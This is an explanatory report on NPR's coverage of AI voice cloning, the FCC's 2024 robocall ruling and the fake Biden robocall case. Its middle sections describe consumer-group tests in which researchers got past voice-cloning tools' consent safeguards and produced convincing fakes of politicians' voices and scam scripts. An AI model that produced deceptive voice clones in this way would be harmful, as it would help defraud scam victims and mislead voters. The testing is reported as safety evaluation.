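# Shannon Bond's reporting on the regulation of AI voice cloning

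## What has Shannon Bond reported about voice cloning, and how easy are the tools to use?

Shannon Bond is a correspondent at NPR, the American public radio network, who has reported on deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Several of the stories deal with voice cloning, which uses AI and a recording of a person to produce new speech that sounds like them. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates telephone, radio and television, ruled that a 1991 law on junk calls covers AI-generated voices, and Bond reported the ruling the same day. These are news stories, so most of the warnings and proposals in them come from people Bond interviewed.

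Bond's job has changed over the years, and some station websites are out of date. WLRN's *Shannon Bond*, a biography above a list of stories from late 2026, describes the beat as the intersection of technology, politics, power and influence. Red River Radio's *Shannon Bond* still gives an older beat, the spread of misleading narratives and false claims, and the footers on many republished stories call Bond a business correspondent. The podcast credits in WNYC's *Shannon Bond appears in the following* list Bond as NPR's disinformation correspondent in September and October 2024 and as its power and influence reporter in February 2025. "Correspondent" is the safe title now, and KVCR's *Stories by Shannon Bond* uses it above bylines from May and June 2026. Bond spent 11 years as a reporter and editor at the Financial Times before joining NPR in 2019.

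### How a tool clones a voice

The user of a voice-cloning tool supplies a short recording of a voice and types a script, and the tool produces an audio file of the script in that voice. Designs vary by company, but many developers first train a neural network on many hours of speech by different people, together with transcripts. The network learns general patterns of speech, such as which sounds go with which letters, how pitch moves across a question, and where pauses fall. The user's recording then supplies the specific voice to be copied.

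Typically the software reduces the recording to a list of numbers that captures features such as pitch, timbre and accent. The network then generates audio of the typed words that matches those numbers. Often it first produces a map of which frequencies sound at each instant, and a last component turns the map into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play. Some newer systems skip the list of numbers and have the network continue the recording as if it were the start of a longer passage. The speaker need never have said any of the words in the script, because the software generates new audio instead of splicing the old recording. The sample can be short because the network has already been trained on speech in general.

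### The stories of 2023 and 2024

These are Bond's stories related to cloned voices or deepfakes generally from those two years. Most of the 2023 dates come from WNYC's list.

- 23 March 2023: *It Takes A Few Dollars And 8 Minutes To Create A Deepfake*, on a professor who faked a lecture by himself.
- 26 March 2023: *AI deepfakes could advance misinformation*, a conversation on air about the same experiment and the coming election.
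- 27 April 2023: *AI-generated deepfakes are moving fast. Policymakers can't keep up*, on possible rules, with a mention of a fake song in the cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd.
- 8 May 2023: *People are trying to claim real videos are deepfakes*, on attempts in court to dismiss genuine recordings as fake.
- 14 November 2023: *YouTube will label AI-generated videos that look real*, on platform policy.
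- 8 February 2024: *The FCC says AI voices in robocalls are illegal*, on the ruling. (A robocall is a phone call placed automatically that plays a recorded or artificial voice.)
- 8 February 2024: *AI fakes raise election risks as lawmakers and tech companies scramble*, on bills in Congress and the states.
- 23 May 2024: *A political consultant faces charges and fines for Biden deepfake robocalls*, on the man behind a fake call in President Biden's voice.
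- 21 December 2024: *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*, a look back at the year.

Two further stories, from May and June 2023, concern fake still images and have no voices in them.

### An $11 lecture

The professor in the first story is Ethan Mollick, who teaches innovation to entrepreneurs and executives at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. In February 2023 Mollick posted a video on LinkedIn in which he appeared to give a talk on entrepreneurship. To make it, he asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to write a script of what Ethan Mollick would say on the subject. He then gave a voice-cloning tool a minute of himself talking about something unrelated ("like cheese", he told NPR), pasted in the script and received a sound file. Another app used the sound file and a photograph to produce a talking figure that moved its mouth and eyes and occasionally shrugged. The video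 cost him $11 and took eight minutes to make.

Bond said that Mollick's clone had a stiff delivery and its mouth moved a little strangely, but that a viewer who did not know him well probably wouldn't think twice. In *A quick and sobering guide to cloning yourself*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick called the results mind-blowing but "not completely convincing" and added that nobody could have done this a few months earlier. Bond did not name the voice tool, but a line from the newsletter that a reader quoted in the comments suggests that it came from ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice software. The same reader thought that one of the company's stock voices, which Mollick had also tried, sounded extremely fake.

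Mollick's experiment is good evidence on cost and speed, at least for a practised user. He had been using such tools heavily for months and jokingly called himself an "AI whisperer". The $11 and eight minutes also covered a script and a moving picture, so the voice alone must have taken less. The experiment gives less support to his larger claim that people could now do this to anyone, because he copied only himself, from his own recording and with his own permission. He also didn't test how many listeners would take the lecture for real, and the remark that a stranger wouldn't think twice is Bond's impression of one video.

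Bond's story describes a fake video of Biden announcing a military draft. The right-wing activist Jack Posobiec had made it and labelled it as AI, but many people shared it without the label. A month earlier, Lajka (2023), in *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy*, had reported for the Associated Press on a doctored Biden video with hundreds of thousands of views. People were already faking the voice of a president, whose speeches supply plenty of clean audio. There was much less evidence about private people. Bond wrote that scammers were using fake audio to pose as relatives in trouble, but gave no count of how often. The data remained poor even for elections, which researchers watched closely. Bond's look back at the end of 2024 cited Zeve Sanderson, who studies digital information at New York University, as saying that nobody had a rigorous sense of how people had used generative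 AI at scale. Bond also wrote that the feared wave of deceptive deepfakes "didn't really materialize".

Early in the radio conversation three days after the Mollick story, the host, Miles Parks, pointed out that experts had warned about deepfakes in every recent election cycle and that little had come of it. Bond answered that the tools had improved and, crucially, that the public could now get them as ordinary apps. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, had made much the same point to Bond in a July 2022 interview, *As tech evolves, deepfakes will become even harder to spot*, saying that anybody could now do what had once taken a film studio or a state. Bond also told Parks that many apps, at least those from the big companies, had some guardrails, but that people were quite good at getting around them. Bond was summarising what sources were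 saying at the time, and two organisations later tested the claim.

### Six tools, 240 clips

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, ran the larger test in May 2024. Its researchers chose the six most popular publicly available voice-cloning tools, ranked by web traffic. They took a sample of about two minutes from one public video of each of eight politicians, including Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Keir Starmer and Emmanuel Macron. They also wrote five false statements that could disturb an election, such as a confession to misusing campaign funds or a warning to avoid the polls because of bomb threats. They tested each tool with every statement in every voice, for 40 clips per tool and 240 in all. They counted a clip as a failure of the tool's safeguards if the voice was recognisable and at least two researchers agreed that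 it could mislead people.

By that standard 193 of the 240 attempts, or 80%, produced a convincing fake. The tools differed a good deal:

| Tool | Convincing | Unconvincing | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Descript | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Veed | 27 | 13 | 0 |
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 1 | 25 |

ElevenLabs, in the bottom row, has a low total because it refused to clone the five American and British politicians, which accounts for all 25 blocked clips. It was the only tool in the test that recognised certain voices and blocked them. It did clone the three politicians from the European Union, and 14 of those 15 clips were convincing, so it was about as good at imitation as the other tools.

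Descript, Invideo AI and Veed instead required a recording of a set statement, which should rule out samples cut from old speeches. The researchers got past this safeguard, and the three tools produced 99 convincing clips out of 120, compared with 94 out of 120 for the other three. Written rules also seemed to make little difference. Speechify's terms banned deceptive clones made without the speaker's consent, while PlayHT had no explicit rule on cloning, misleading content or elections, but both tools produced convincing clips every time.

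The 80% figure is uncertain because the judges worked for the organisation that ran the test, knew that every clip was fake, and were gathering evidence for an argument that regulators should step in. Ordinary listeners hearing a mix of real and fake clips might have given a lower or higher figure. The 240 clips also come from only 48 pairings of a tool with a voice, so they are not 240 independent tests. The figure includes successes that took some determination, so it measures what a motivated person could get out of the tools. That makes it appropriate for judging safeguards, but it slightly overstates how easy the tools are to use. The differences between tools are more reliable, because the same researchers applied the same standard to all six, and whether a tool blocked an attempt doesn't depend on a listener's judgment.

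The same organisation cites a 697% rise in one year in "voice" incidents recorded in a database kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That figure comes from a keyword search and would rise with press attention as well as with misuse.

Huo Jingnan, not Bond, wrote NPR's story on the test, *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards*. The version on Jefferson Public Radio's site includes a response from only one company, ElevenLabs. It said that it actively blocks "the voices of public figures at high risk of misuse", that it had more work to do, and that it hoped competitors would add similar features. Descript, Invideo AI, Veed, Speechify and PlayHT did not respond before publication. ElevenLabs' technology had produced the fake Biden voice in the January robocall, and Bond's February story on lawmaking cites a Bloomberg report that the company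 banned the account involved. By May, the company was blocking Biden's voice, among others.

### A voice that nobody would recognise

The second test involved a private person, whom a list of protected politicians would not cover. In March 2025 the nonprofit Consumer Reports published a review of six companies: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its investigators tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required users to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, confirming that they had the legal right to the voice. Descript required users to record themselves reading a consent statement. Resemble AI also required more than a ticked box, but the investigators found weaknesses in both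 companies' checks.

ElevenLabs came out best in 2024 but was in the weaker group in 2025. The two results are compatible because the company could recognise Biden but had no comparable way to tell whether an unknown employee had consented. The 2025 result is the relevant one for the family-emergency scams that Bond mentioned in 2023.

Consumer Reports says in its summary, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, that four of the six companies fail to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. It wants companies to add a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent, and it argues that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the review's sample was small, that some of the information came from the companies themselves, and that not all of them replied. Those limits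 matter more for the findings on how companies handle customers' data than for the finding about the ticked box, which anyone could see on the screen.

### The tools in 2026

The most detailed account for 2026 is a complaint about Speechify that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, addressed to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, on 27 July. Law students at UCLA prepared it. According to Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), a user uploads a clip of between 5 and 60 seconds, or records one in the browser, and the software builds a cloned voice from it. Mollick had used a full minute in 2023. The researchers in the 2024 test chose to use two minutes, which was not necessarily the minimum the tools would accept.

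The complaint also argues that anyone with five seconds of recorded speech is a potential victim. That goes further than the evidence, because five seconds is the shortest clip the tool accepts, and a clone made from so little audio may well sound worse than one made from a minute. Still, voicemail greetings often run longer than five seconds.

Speechify advertises its cheapest plan with voice cloning at $19 a month, but the group says the company charges for a full year at once, which would make the first bill $228. That is much more than Mollick's $11, but still not much of an obstacle to a fraudster. The group alleges that users tick a box to declare that they have the right to the voice and that nobody checks. It says a second safeguard, which requires the user to read out a script, is ineffective. Its testers report that they cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it deliver the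 same message as the New Hampshire robocall. They also used cloned and stock voices to read out known scam scripts, including a grandchild's plea for bail money.

These are allegations from a group that wants the authorities to act, but they agree with what two other organisations found at the same company, in 2024 with politicians' voices and in 2025 with an employee's voice. The complaint is weaker on the scale of the harm, because the $3.5 billion it cites in reported losses to impostor scams in 2025 includes scams that did not use a cloned voice. It also does not establish whether ElevenLabs and Lovo still require customers only to tick a box.

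## What did the FCC decide in February 2024?

On 8 February 2024, Bond reported that the FCC had ruled robocalls with AI-generated voices illegal. The ruling dealt with callers because the FCC regulates phone calls, not the companies that sell voice-cloning software. According to Bond's report, the agency could fine violators and block the phone companies that carry the calls, victims could sue, and state attorneys general would have additional tools against offenders. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chairwoman, said the agency was putting the fraudsters behind such calls "on notice".

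Most of these powers already existed. The FCC had issued a declaratory ruling, in which an agency states how an existing law applies without writing a new rule. That law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), already provided for fines and private lawsuits. The blocking power comes from separate FCC rules, which let the agency tell other phone companies to refuse a carrier's traffic. The ruling weakened a possible defence that a law from 1991 doesn't cover voices made with AI.

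### The law and its penalties

The TCPA, in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, forbids calls to cellphones, emergency lines, hospital rooms and a few other places using an autodialer or "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Emergency calls are exempt, as are calls made with the prior express consent of the person called. The law also forbids delivering a message to a home line in such a voice without consent, but Congress let the FCC exempt calls "not made for a commercial purpose" from this second ban. The law does not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice".

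Someone who receives an unlawful call can ask a court to stop the calls and can claim $500 per violation or their actual loss, whichever is greater. If the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly, the judge may award up to three times that amount.

If a company used a cloned voice to leave two sales messages on each of 1,000 cellphones without anyone's consent, it would commit 2,000 violations. At $500 per violation, each recipient could claim $1,000, for a total of $1 million. A judge could raise those amounts to as much as $3,000 and $3 million. Someone who sent $9,000 to a scammer using a grandchild's cloned voice could sue for the $9,000 instead of the $500, and a judge could raise that to as much as $27,000.

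FCC fines are separate and go to the government. The agency must first send the caller a notice, which can cover only violations from the previous year, or the previous four years if the caller intended to break the law. The FCC can also add up to $10,000 to the penalty for intentional violations.

### Why an AI voice counts as "artificial"

The FCC's ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), has 11 numbered paragraphs. Its main reasoning is that cloned voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". This applies both to imitations of real people and to voices invented by software. If the AI uses recorded speech, the call may also count as "prerecorded", and either kind of voice is enough for the law to apply.

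The FCC cited two precedents. In Trim v. Reward Zone (2023), a federal appeals court had described an artificial voice as including a humanlike sound "originated by artificial intelligence", but the case was about text messages, so the court did not decide anything about calls. In 2020, the FCC itself had ruled on soundboard software, which lets a call-centre worker press buttons to play recorded phrases. It found that the worker's presence did not turn a recording into a live call. In 2024, the FCC applied the same reasoning to AI and refused to make an exception for software said to offer the equivalent of a live agent.

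This works well for ordinary cloning, where someone types a script and the software speaks it. Software that changes a person's voice while they talk is harder to classify, because a person really is speaking. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the ruling depends on whether a real person is speaking in real time. By that test, a scammer talking live through a voice changer might escape the TCPA. But the FCC also wrote that the law covers technology that uses an audio clip to make it seem that a particular person is on the line, which suggests the law might apply to the scammer after all. The FCC did not address live voice changers directly.

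The FCC had begun considering the question before the fake Biden call. On 16 November 2023 it released a notice of inquiry, which asks for information without proposing a rule, and wrote that voice cloning appeared to fall within the existing ban. On 16 January 2024 the attorneys general of 26 states urged the agency to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. USTelecom, a trade group for phone companies, also asked for explicit guidance, and no commenter opposed the FCC's conclusions.

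The Biden call may well have hurried the FCC, but it can't have prompted the attorneys general's letter, which they wrote five days before the call went out. The agency adopted the ruling on 2 February and released it on 8 February, with immediate effect. The vote was unanimous and, as the law firm Cooley noted in *FCC* (2024), bipartisan.

### Are such calls illegal?

The word "illegal" came from the FCC, which titled its news release *FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal*, and Bond's headline attributed the claim to the agency. Bond's story does not mention consent, although it quotes Rosenworcel referring to "unsolicited" robocalls. In a statement attached to the ruling, Rosenworcel was more exact, saying the calls were illegal "unless callers have obtained prior express consent". By October 2024, the FCC's consumer guide used the softer phrase "illegal in many cases". Bond's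 version was accurate enough for people worried about scams, since scammers don't have consent, but it would have misled a business or campaign that was planning calls.

If a chain of dental clinics calls cellphones with a clone of an actor's voice to advertise tooth whitening, each call is illegal under the TCPA unless the person called has agreed beforehand. Because the calls are advertising, FCC rules require the consent in writing, and the message must name the business at the start and offer a way to opt out of further calls.

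The TCPA requires the consent of the person called, but not the actor's permission, the subject of the tick-boxes that Consumer Reports criticised. The actor would have to rely on other laws. The ruling also does not require the clinics to disclose that the voice is AI-generated.

Charities and political campaigns have more freedom when they call landlines. The FCC has used its power to exempt non-commercial calls, and according to its consumer guide, campaigns may make prerecorded calls to landlines "even without prior express consent". These calls must still identify the caller and, within two seconds of doing so, offer an automated way to opt out by voice or keypress. The statute also requires the FCC to limit how many exempt calls a person can receive from one caller.

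On the day of the ruling, Robert Weissman, the president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, objected to this gap in the group's *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can’t Solve the Larger Problem*. He welcomed the decision but warned that the ban on artificial voices generally does not apply to non-commercial calls, so it would not solve the problem of AI calls about elections. His warning fairly describes the rules for landlines, but many Americans have only cellphones, and the cellphone ban has no general exception for non-commercial calls. The lack of an exception is why the advocacy group Club for Growth asked the FCC in 2026 to exempt political calls, as Rouzer reported in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (2026).

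The ruling also covers an AI agent that places a call and holds a conversation. It does not cover one that answers a customer's call, because the duties apply only to outbound calls. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a call that a human begins and then hands over to an AI agent. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided Howard v. Republican National Committee, which concerned a text message with a video attached. Backman and Taub (2026) report in *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback* that the court concluded the restriction applies only when a call begins with the artificial or prerecorded voice.

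A trial court in Illinois heard a more relevant case, about a recording played partway through a live operator's call. According to JD Supra's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call*, the court reasoned that "making" a call means dialling or starting it, so the later recording did not break the law. Neither case involved an AI agent, but a call centre could use the same reasoning to argue that it does not need consent if a human says "hello" first. The FCC's refusal to exempt substitutes for live agents does not clearly answer that argument.

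### Scammers and honest businesses

A scammer who is already committing fraud will not ask for consent, and the ruling cannot block the call, but it does make a case easier to prove. Under the TCPA, a state attorney general has to show only that the call used an artificial voice and that the person called had not agreed to it, not that the caller meant to cheat anyone. The FCC also suggested that a consent requirement would teach people to be cautious about such calls. This seems optimistic, because someone who hears a grandchild begging for bail money is unlikely to think about whether the caller needed consent.

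Finding the caller is a bigger problem. Scammers can use caller ID spoofing, which makes a call show a false number, and many of them may be abroad. The TCPA applies to calls from abroad to people in the United States, but a court award is worth little if nobody can find the caller.

The companies that help place the calls are easier to identify. In 2015 the FCC stated that a company can be so involved in placing a call that it counts as having initiated it. One factor is whether the company knowingly let customers use its calling platform for unlawful purposes. Victims can therefore sue such a company, though they would have to prove what it knew or did.

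The ruling also covers harmless calls. A garage that uses a synthetic voice to tell customers their cars are ready needs the same kind of permission as one that plays a recording. The FCC acknowledged that not all AI-generated calls are deceptive or annoying, but said people can choose for themselves whether to receive them. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, Commissioner Gomez (2024) wrote of the need to balance the technology's benefits against its risks.

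The FCC's reply is reasonable for the garage, which can ask customers for consent when they drop off their cars. It doesn't help a company that wants to call strangers with an AI voice, but Congress passed the TCPA largely to restrict such automated calls. The penalties fall unevenly, however. An identifiable business that makes a paperwork mistake may face a class action, while the person who cloned the grandchild's voice will probably never appear in court.

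### McLaughlin and the weight of an FCC ruling

The FCC's reading of the TCPA had more force in 2024 than it has now. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025), seven federal appeals courts had held that trial judges must follow the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA. They reasoned that the Hobbs Act gives appeals courts exclusive power to decide whether FCC orders are valid.

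The Supreme Court rejected that view on 20 June 2025 in McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson, a dispute over faxed advertisements. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, the 6–3 decision requires trial judges to interpret the law themselves, while giving the agency's interpretation "appropriate respect". Telecompetitor's *Supreme Court Weakens Influence of FCC on Lower Courts* quotes Justice Elena Kagan, who argued in dissent that people who passed up an early chance to challenge an agency's action may not contest its validity in a later lawsuit.

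A caller sued over a cloned voice can therefore argue that the FCC misread the law. In *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025), a lawyer writing for the legal blog TCPAWorld expects that argument to fail. The lawyer concedes that an AI agent composing replies in real time may not be "prerecorded", but maintains that nobody can plausibly deny that artificial intelligence is "artificial". The conclusion is probably right, but this is a weak reason for it, because the statute is about the voice and what engineers call the technology shouldn't matter. The FCC's own reason, that no person is speaking, is better and doesn't depend on deference to the agency.

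The duty to get consent in writing is more vulnerable. Congress required only "prior express consent", and the FCC added the written form for telemarketing. In January 2025, before McLaughlin, the Eleventh Circuit struck down a different FCC rule on consent. *Top Six TCPA/Robocall Developments 2024-2025*, a review by the National Consumer Law Center, quotes the court's opinion that the agency had exceeded its authority by trying to redefine "prior express consent".

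In March 2026 a federal court in Maryland rejected the written-consent standard in Bradley v. DentalPlans.com (*TCPA Tracker*, 2026). If a judge took the same view, the dental clinics with the cloned actor might need only spoken consent. The landline exemption is probably safer, because Congress expressly authorized the FCC to make it.

Judges also disagree about the law's basic terms. The Ninth Circuit held in Howard that text messages are "calls", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026). Six months later, the Seventh Circuit held that they are not "telephone calls" under the TCPA's do-not-call provision, according to Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"*. The courts were interpreting different provisions, so the decisions don't directly conflict. But state attorneys general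 now have less of "the certainty of authority" that Commissioner Geoffrey Starks gave as one reason for backing the 2024 ruling.

### AI voices in court

The clearest decision on a cloned voice is *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. The League sued along with three residents who had received the fake Biden call on their home landlines. On 26 March 2025, three months before *McLaughlin*, Judge Steven McAuliffe refused to dismiss their TCPA claim against two companies that had allegedly helped to send the calls.

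The companies challenged that claim by arguing that they had not initiated the calls and that political calls to landlines are exempt. They did not dispute that the voice was artificial. McAuliffe did not decide whether the exemption applied, because even an exempt call needs a proper opt-out, and this one told people to call the personal number of a former state party leader. He relied on the FCC's interpretations, including the one from 2015, on the question of who had initiated the calls. A trial judge would now have to assess those interpretations independently. McAuliffe decided only that the alleged facts, if proved, could make the companies liable.

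Other lawsuits concern ordinary marketing. In Finley v. Altrua Ministries, described in Mondaq's *Let's Be Real*, a man alleges that he received at least five messages in an AI-generated voice on his cellphone without his consent. If he proved all five, he could claim $2,500, or up to $7,500 for willful or knowing violations. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reports a proposed class action, filed in Texas in July 2026, against a Michigan law firm and two affiliates that allegedly used AI-generated calls to find clients. These are accusations, and they do not establish how a court would treat an AI agent.

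Some defendants have argued that the TCPA doesn't apply because they didn't use an autodialer. A federal court in New Jersey rejected that argument in May 2026, according to National Law Review, and held that an artificial voice is enough for a claim. The statute's wording supports this, since the cellphone ban lists autodialers and artificial voices as alternatives and the ban for home lines doesn't mention autodialers.

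A plaintiff also has to give the court some reason to believe that the voice was artificial or recorded. In Blair v. Assurance IQ, the plaintiff cited generic voicemails that arrived at suspicious times and whose tone and cadence "sounded unnaturally perfect". Mondaq's *Timing, Content and Unnatural Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive* reports that the judge let the case proceed but dismissed the claim for triple damages because the plaintiff had not adequately alleged willful or knowing violations. Such complaints will be harder to write as the software improves, because a person who hears a convincing clone may notice nothing odd about the voice.

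## What happened after the fake Biden robocall?

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of phones in the state received a call that sounded like Joe Biden. The voice complained that Republicans were trying to draw Democrats into their primary ("What a bunch of malarkey") and told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." It said that voting on Tuesday would only help Donald Trump. Biden had never recorded the message, and its advice was false, since people who vote in a primary can vote again in November.

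Biden was not on the ballot, because New Hampshire and the national Democratic Party disagreed over the state's early place in the primary calendar. Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state party, was running a write-in campaign for him. Keith reported in *New Hampshire investigates a robocall that was made to sound like Biden* that Sullivan was out to dinner when she saw ten missed calls. The caller had spoofed her number, so people who wanted to complain or ask questions called her. Biden still won the primary as a write-in candidate.

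### Who made and carried the call

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the robocall. The fullest account is in the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which imposed a fine on him and draws on subpoenaed emails and a recorded interview with him. Kramer wrote the script and emailed it to an acquaintance at 8:57 on the morning before the calls. By 10:13 the acquaintance had used ElevenLabs' software to make two versions in Biden's voice and sent them back. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. Connecticut Public's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* identifies the acquaintance as Paul Carpenter, a street magician from Louisiana.

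Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which plays clients' messages to lists of phone numbers, to place the calls. Voice Broadcasting used equipment from Life Corporation, which has the same owners, and Life passed calls to Lingo Telecom, a phone company that put them on the public network. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a closing sentence, not in Biden's voice, that told people to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls.

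Kramer had asked for about 25,000 calls. Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 in about an hour, the last at 7:12 p.m. The number of people who listened is less certain, because some calls will have gone to voicemail or unanswered, and Kramer told investigators that he had sent the message to 5,000 registered Democrats.

### A warning about AI?

Kramer has said he made the fake to warn people about AI. He testified at his trial that he kept getting calls from people using AI in campaigns, worried about the lack of rules, and made a New Year's resolution to act. He recalled thinking, "This is going to be my one good deed this year," Ramer reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

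Some of the evidence fits this. Kramer told investigators that he chose Sullivan partly for her media contacts and knew she "would blow it up", which makes sense if he wanted the fake to become news. But the morning after the calls, he texted Carpenter a link to an article about them with the message "shhhhhhh". According to Carpenter, Kramer also said that nobody could trace a spoofed call, and later asked Carpenter to delete their emails. Kramer took responsibility on 26 February, five weeks after the calls and three days after Carpenter had gone public.

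In a radio interview, Kramer compared himself to someone who gets through airport security to show its flaws. But such a tester reports the flaw promptly, and Kramer let voters go to the polls without telling them the call was fake. He had also been working for Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the nomination. Phillips denied knowing about the scheme, and Kramer said his contract covered only getting Phillips on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. Kramer may well have wanted new rules, but his method depended on voters believing a lie about their election.

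### The fines

On 23 May 2024, Bond reported that the FCC had that day proposed fining Kramer $6 million and Lingo $2 million. She noted that the FCC had not yet made a final decision and that Kramer could still respond. She also reported that Kramer faced 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate, in four New Hampshire counties.

Lingo settled in August 2024, agreeing to pay $1 million and check its customers more thoroughly. American phone companies attach a digital signature to calls, and the highest grade means that the company knows its customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number shown. When the FCC (2024) announced the proposed fines, it explained that Lingo had given that grade to calls carrying Sullivan's number, which made other phone companies less likely to suspect spoofing. Perkins Coie's *FCC Fines Telecom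 That Transmitted AI-Generated Deepfake Robocalls Impersonating President Biden* (2024) reports that Lingo had relied on Life's assurances, its own earlier research and a 16-year relationship. The law firm found no indication in the settlement that Lingo knew what the calls contained.

The FCC finalized Kramer's $6 million fine on 26 September 2024. He had confirmed receiving the proposal by email but gave no substantive reply. The agency started from $1,000 per spoofed call, doubled it because the conduct was deliberate, egregious and harmful, and multiplied it by the 3,000 calls its staff had verified. At the same rate, the fine for all 9,581 calls would have been about $19.2 million. Commissioner Nathan Simington, who had approved the proposal in May, dissented from the final order.

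In a statement attached to the order, Rosenworcel warned anyone who made such calls that "we will find you and you will pay". Kramer told the Associated Press in June 2025 that he would not pay the FCC's fine, and he was still refusing that November.

The law was surprisingly favorable to Kramer. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1, in a dispute over fines on mobile phone companies, that FCC orders to pay such fines are not binding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a person who ignores an order owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury that gives the FCC's findings no weight. No interest builds up in the meantime. The department has five years from the order to sue, which gives it until September 2029 in Kramer's case.

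The Justice Department's *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction* announced a judgment in one such suit, in Montana, against a man named Rhodes over thousands of spoofed calls. The evidence in a suit against Kramer would be strong, because in the recorded interview he called his use of Sullivan's number "a deliberate move by me". He could still argue about his intent, since spoofing is unlawful only if the caller means to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something.

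### An acquittal and a default judgment

By the time of the criminal trial, prosecutors had combined the charges from the different counties into 11 felony and 11 misdemeanor counts, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Each felony carried up to seven years in prison. On 13 June 2025, a jury in Belknap County acquitted Kramer of all 22 counts.

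Kramer had admitted orchestrating the calls, so the defence argued that the state's laws did not cover them. It called the primary a meaningless straw poll, because the national party had not sanctioned it, and said the voter suppression law therefore did not apply. It also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. Juries don't give reasons, so it is unclear which argument worked. Both depended on unusual features of New Hampshire's 2024 primary, so a defendant who cloned the voice of a candidate on an ordinary ballot could not use them.

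The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting-rights group, and three voters had meanwhile sued Kramer and the three companies. The plaintiffs dropped their claims against Lingo in March 2025. Voice Broadcasting and Life then settled and agreed to a compliance plan to keep similar calls off their systems, according to the League's page on the case.

Kramer never answered the suit. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc proposed that he pay each of the three voters $7,500 (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Report and Recommendation*, 2025). The sum was $500 under the TCPA plus $2,000 under New Hampshire's election laws, tripled because he had acted knowingly. The voters had recognised the fake and voted anyway, but the court had already held that an attempt to intimidate or coerce voters is enough to violate the Voting Rights Act. Nobody objected, and McAuliffe (*Order*,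 2025) approved the proposal on 20 November.

The judgment also bars Kramer nationwide from using an autodialer to make election calls with a recording that convincingly misrepresents what someone said, unless that person has consented. Unlike the TCPA, this protects the person whose voice is copied, but it binds only Kramer.

Kramer said he would not pay this either. The Associated Press's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* quotes him as saying he never responded "because I was already acquitted on 22 counts". But the court had formally recorded his failure to respond in August 2024, more than nine months before the acquittal. Even an earlier acquittal would not have ended the civil case, because the voters had to prove their claims only on the balance of the evidence.

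The League of Women Voters called the ruling a "critical precedent" against the use of AI as a weapon in elections, which is a bit generous. Because the defendant stayed away, the court treated the factual allegations as true, and nobody tested them. Saint-Marc also assumed, without deciding, that private groups can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act, a point on which courts disagree. McAuliffe's earlier refusal to dismiss the claims against Voice Broadcasting and Life is more useful to future plaintiffs because lawyers on both sides argued it.

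### Did the FCC enforce its February ruling?

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, noting in its order that a violation of that law does not depend on the content of the call. Kramer could have faced the same charge if he had hired a human mimic and shown Sullivan's number, but not if he had used the cloned voice and shown his own. The FCC mentioned the February ruling as background and treated the cloned voice as further evidence of an intent to deceive and a reason for a larger fine.

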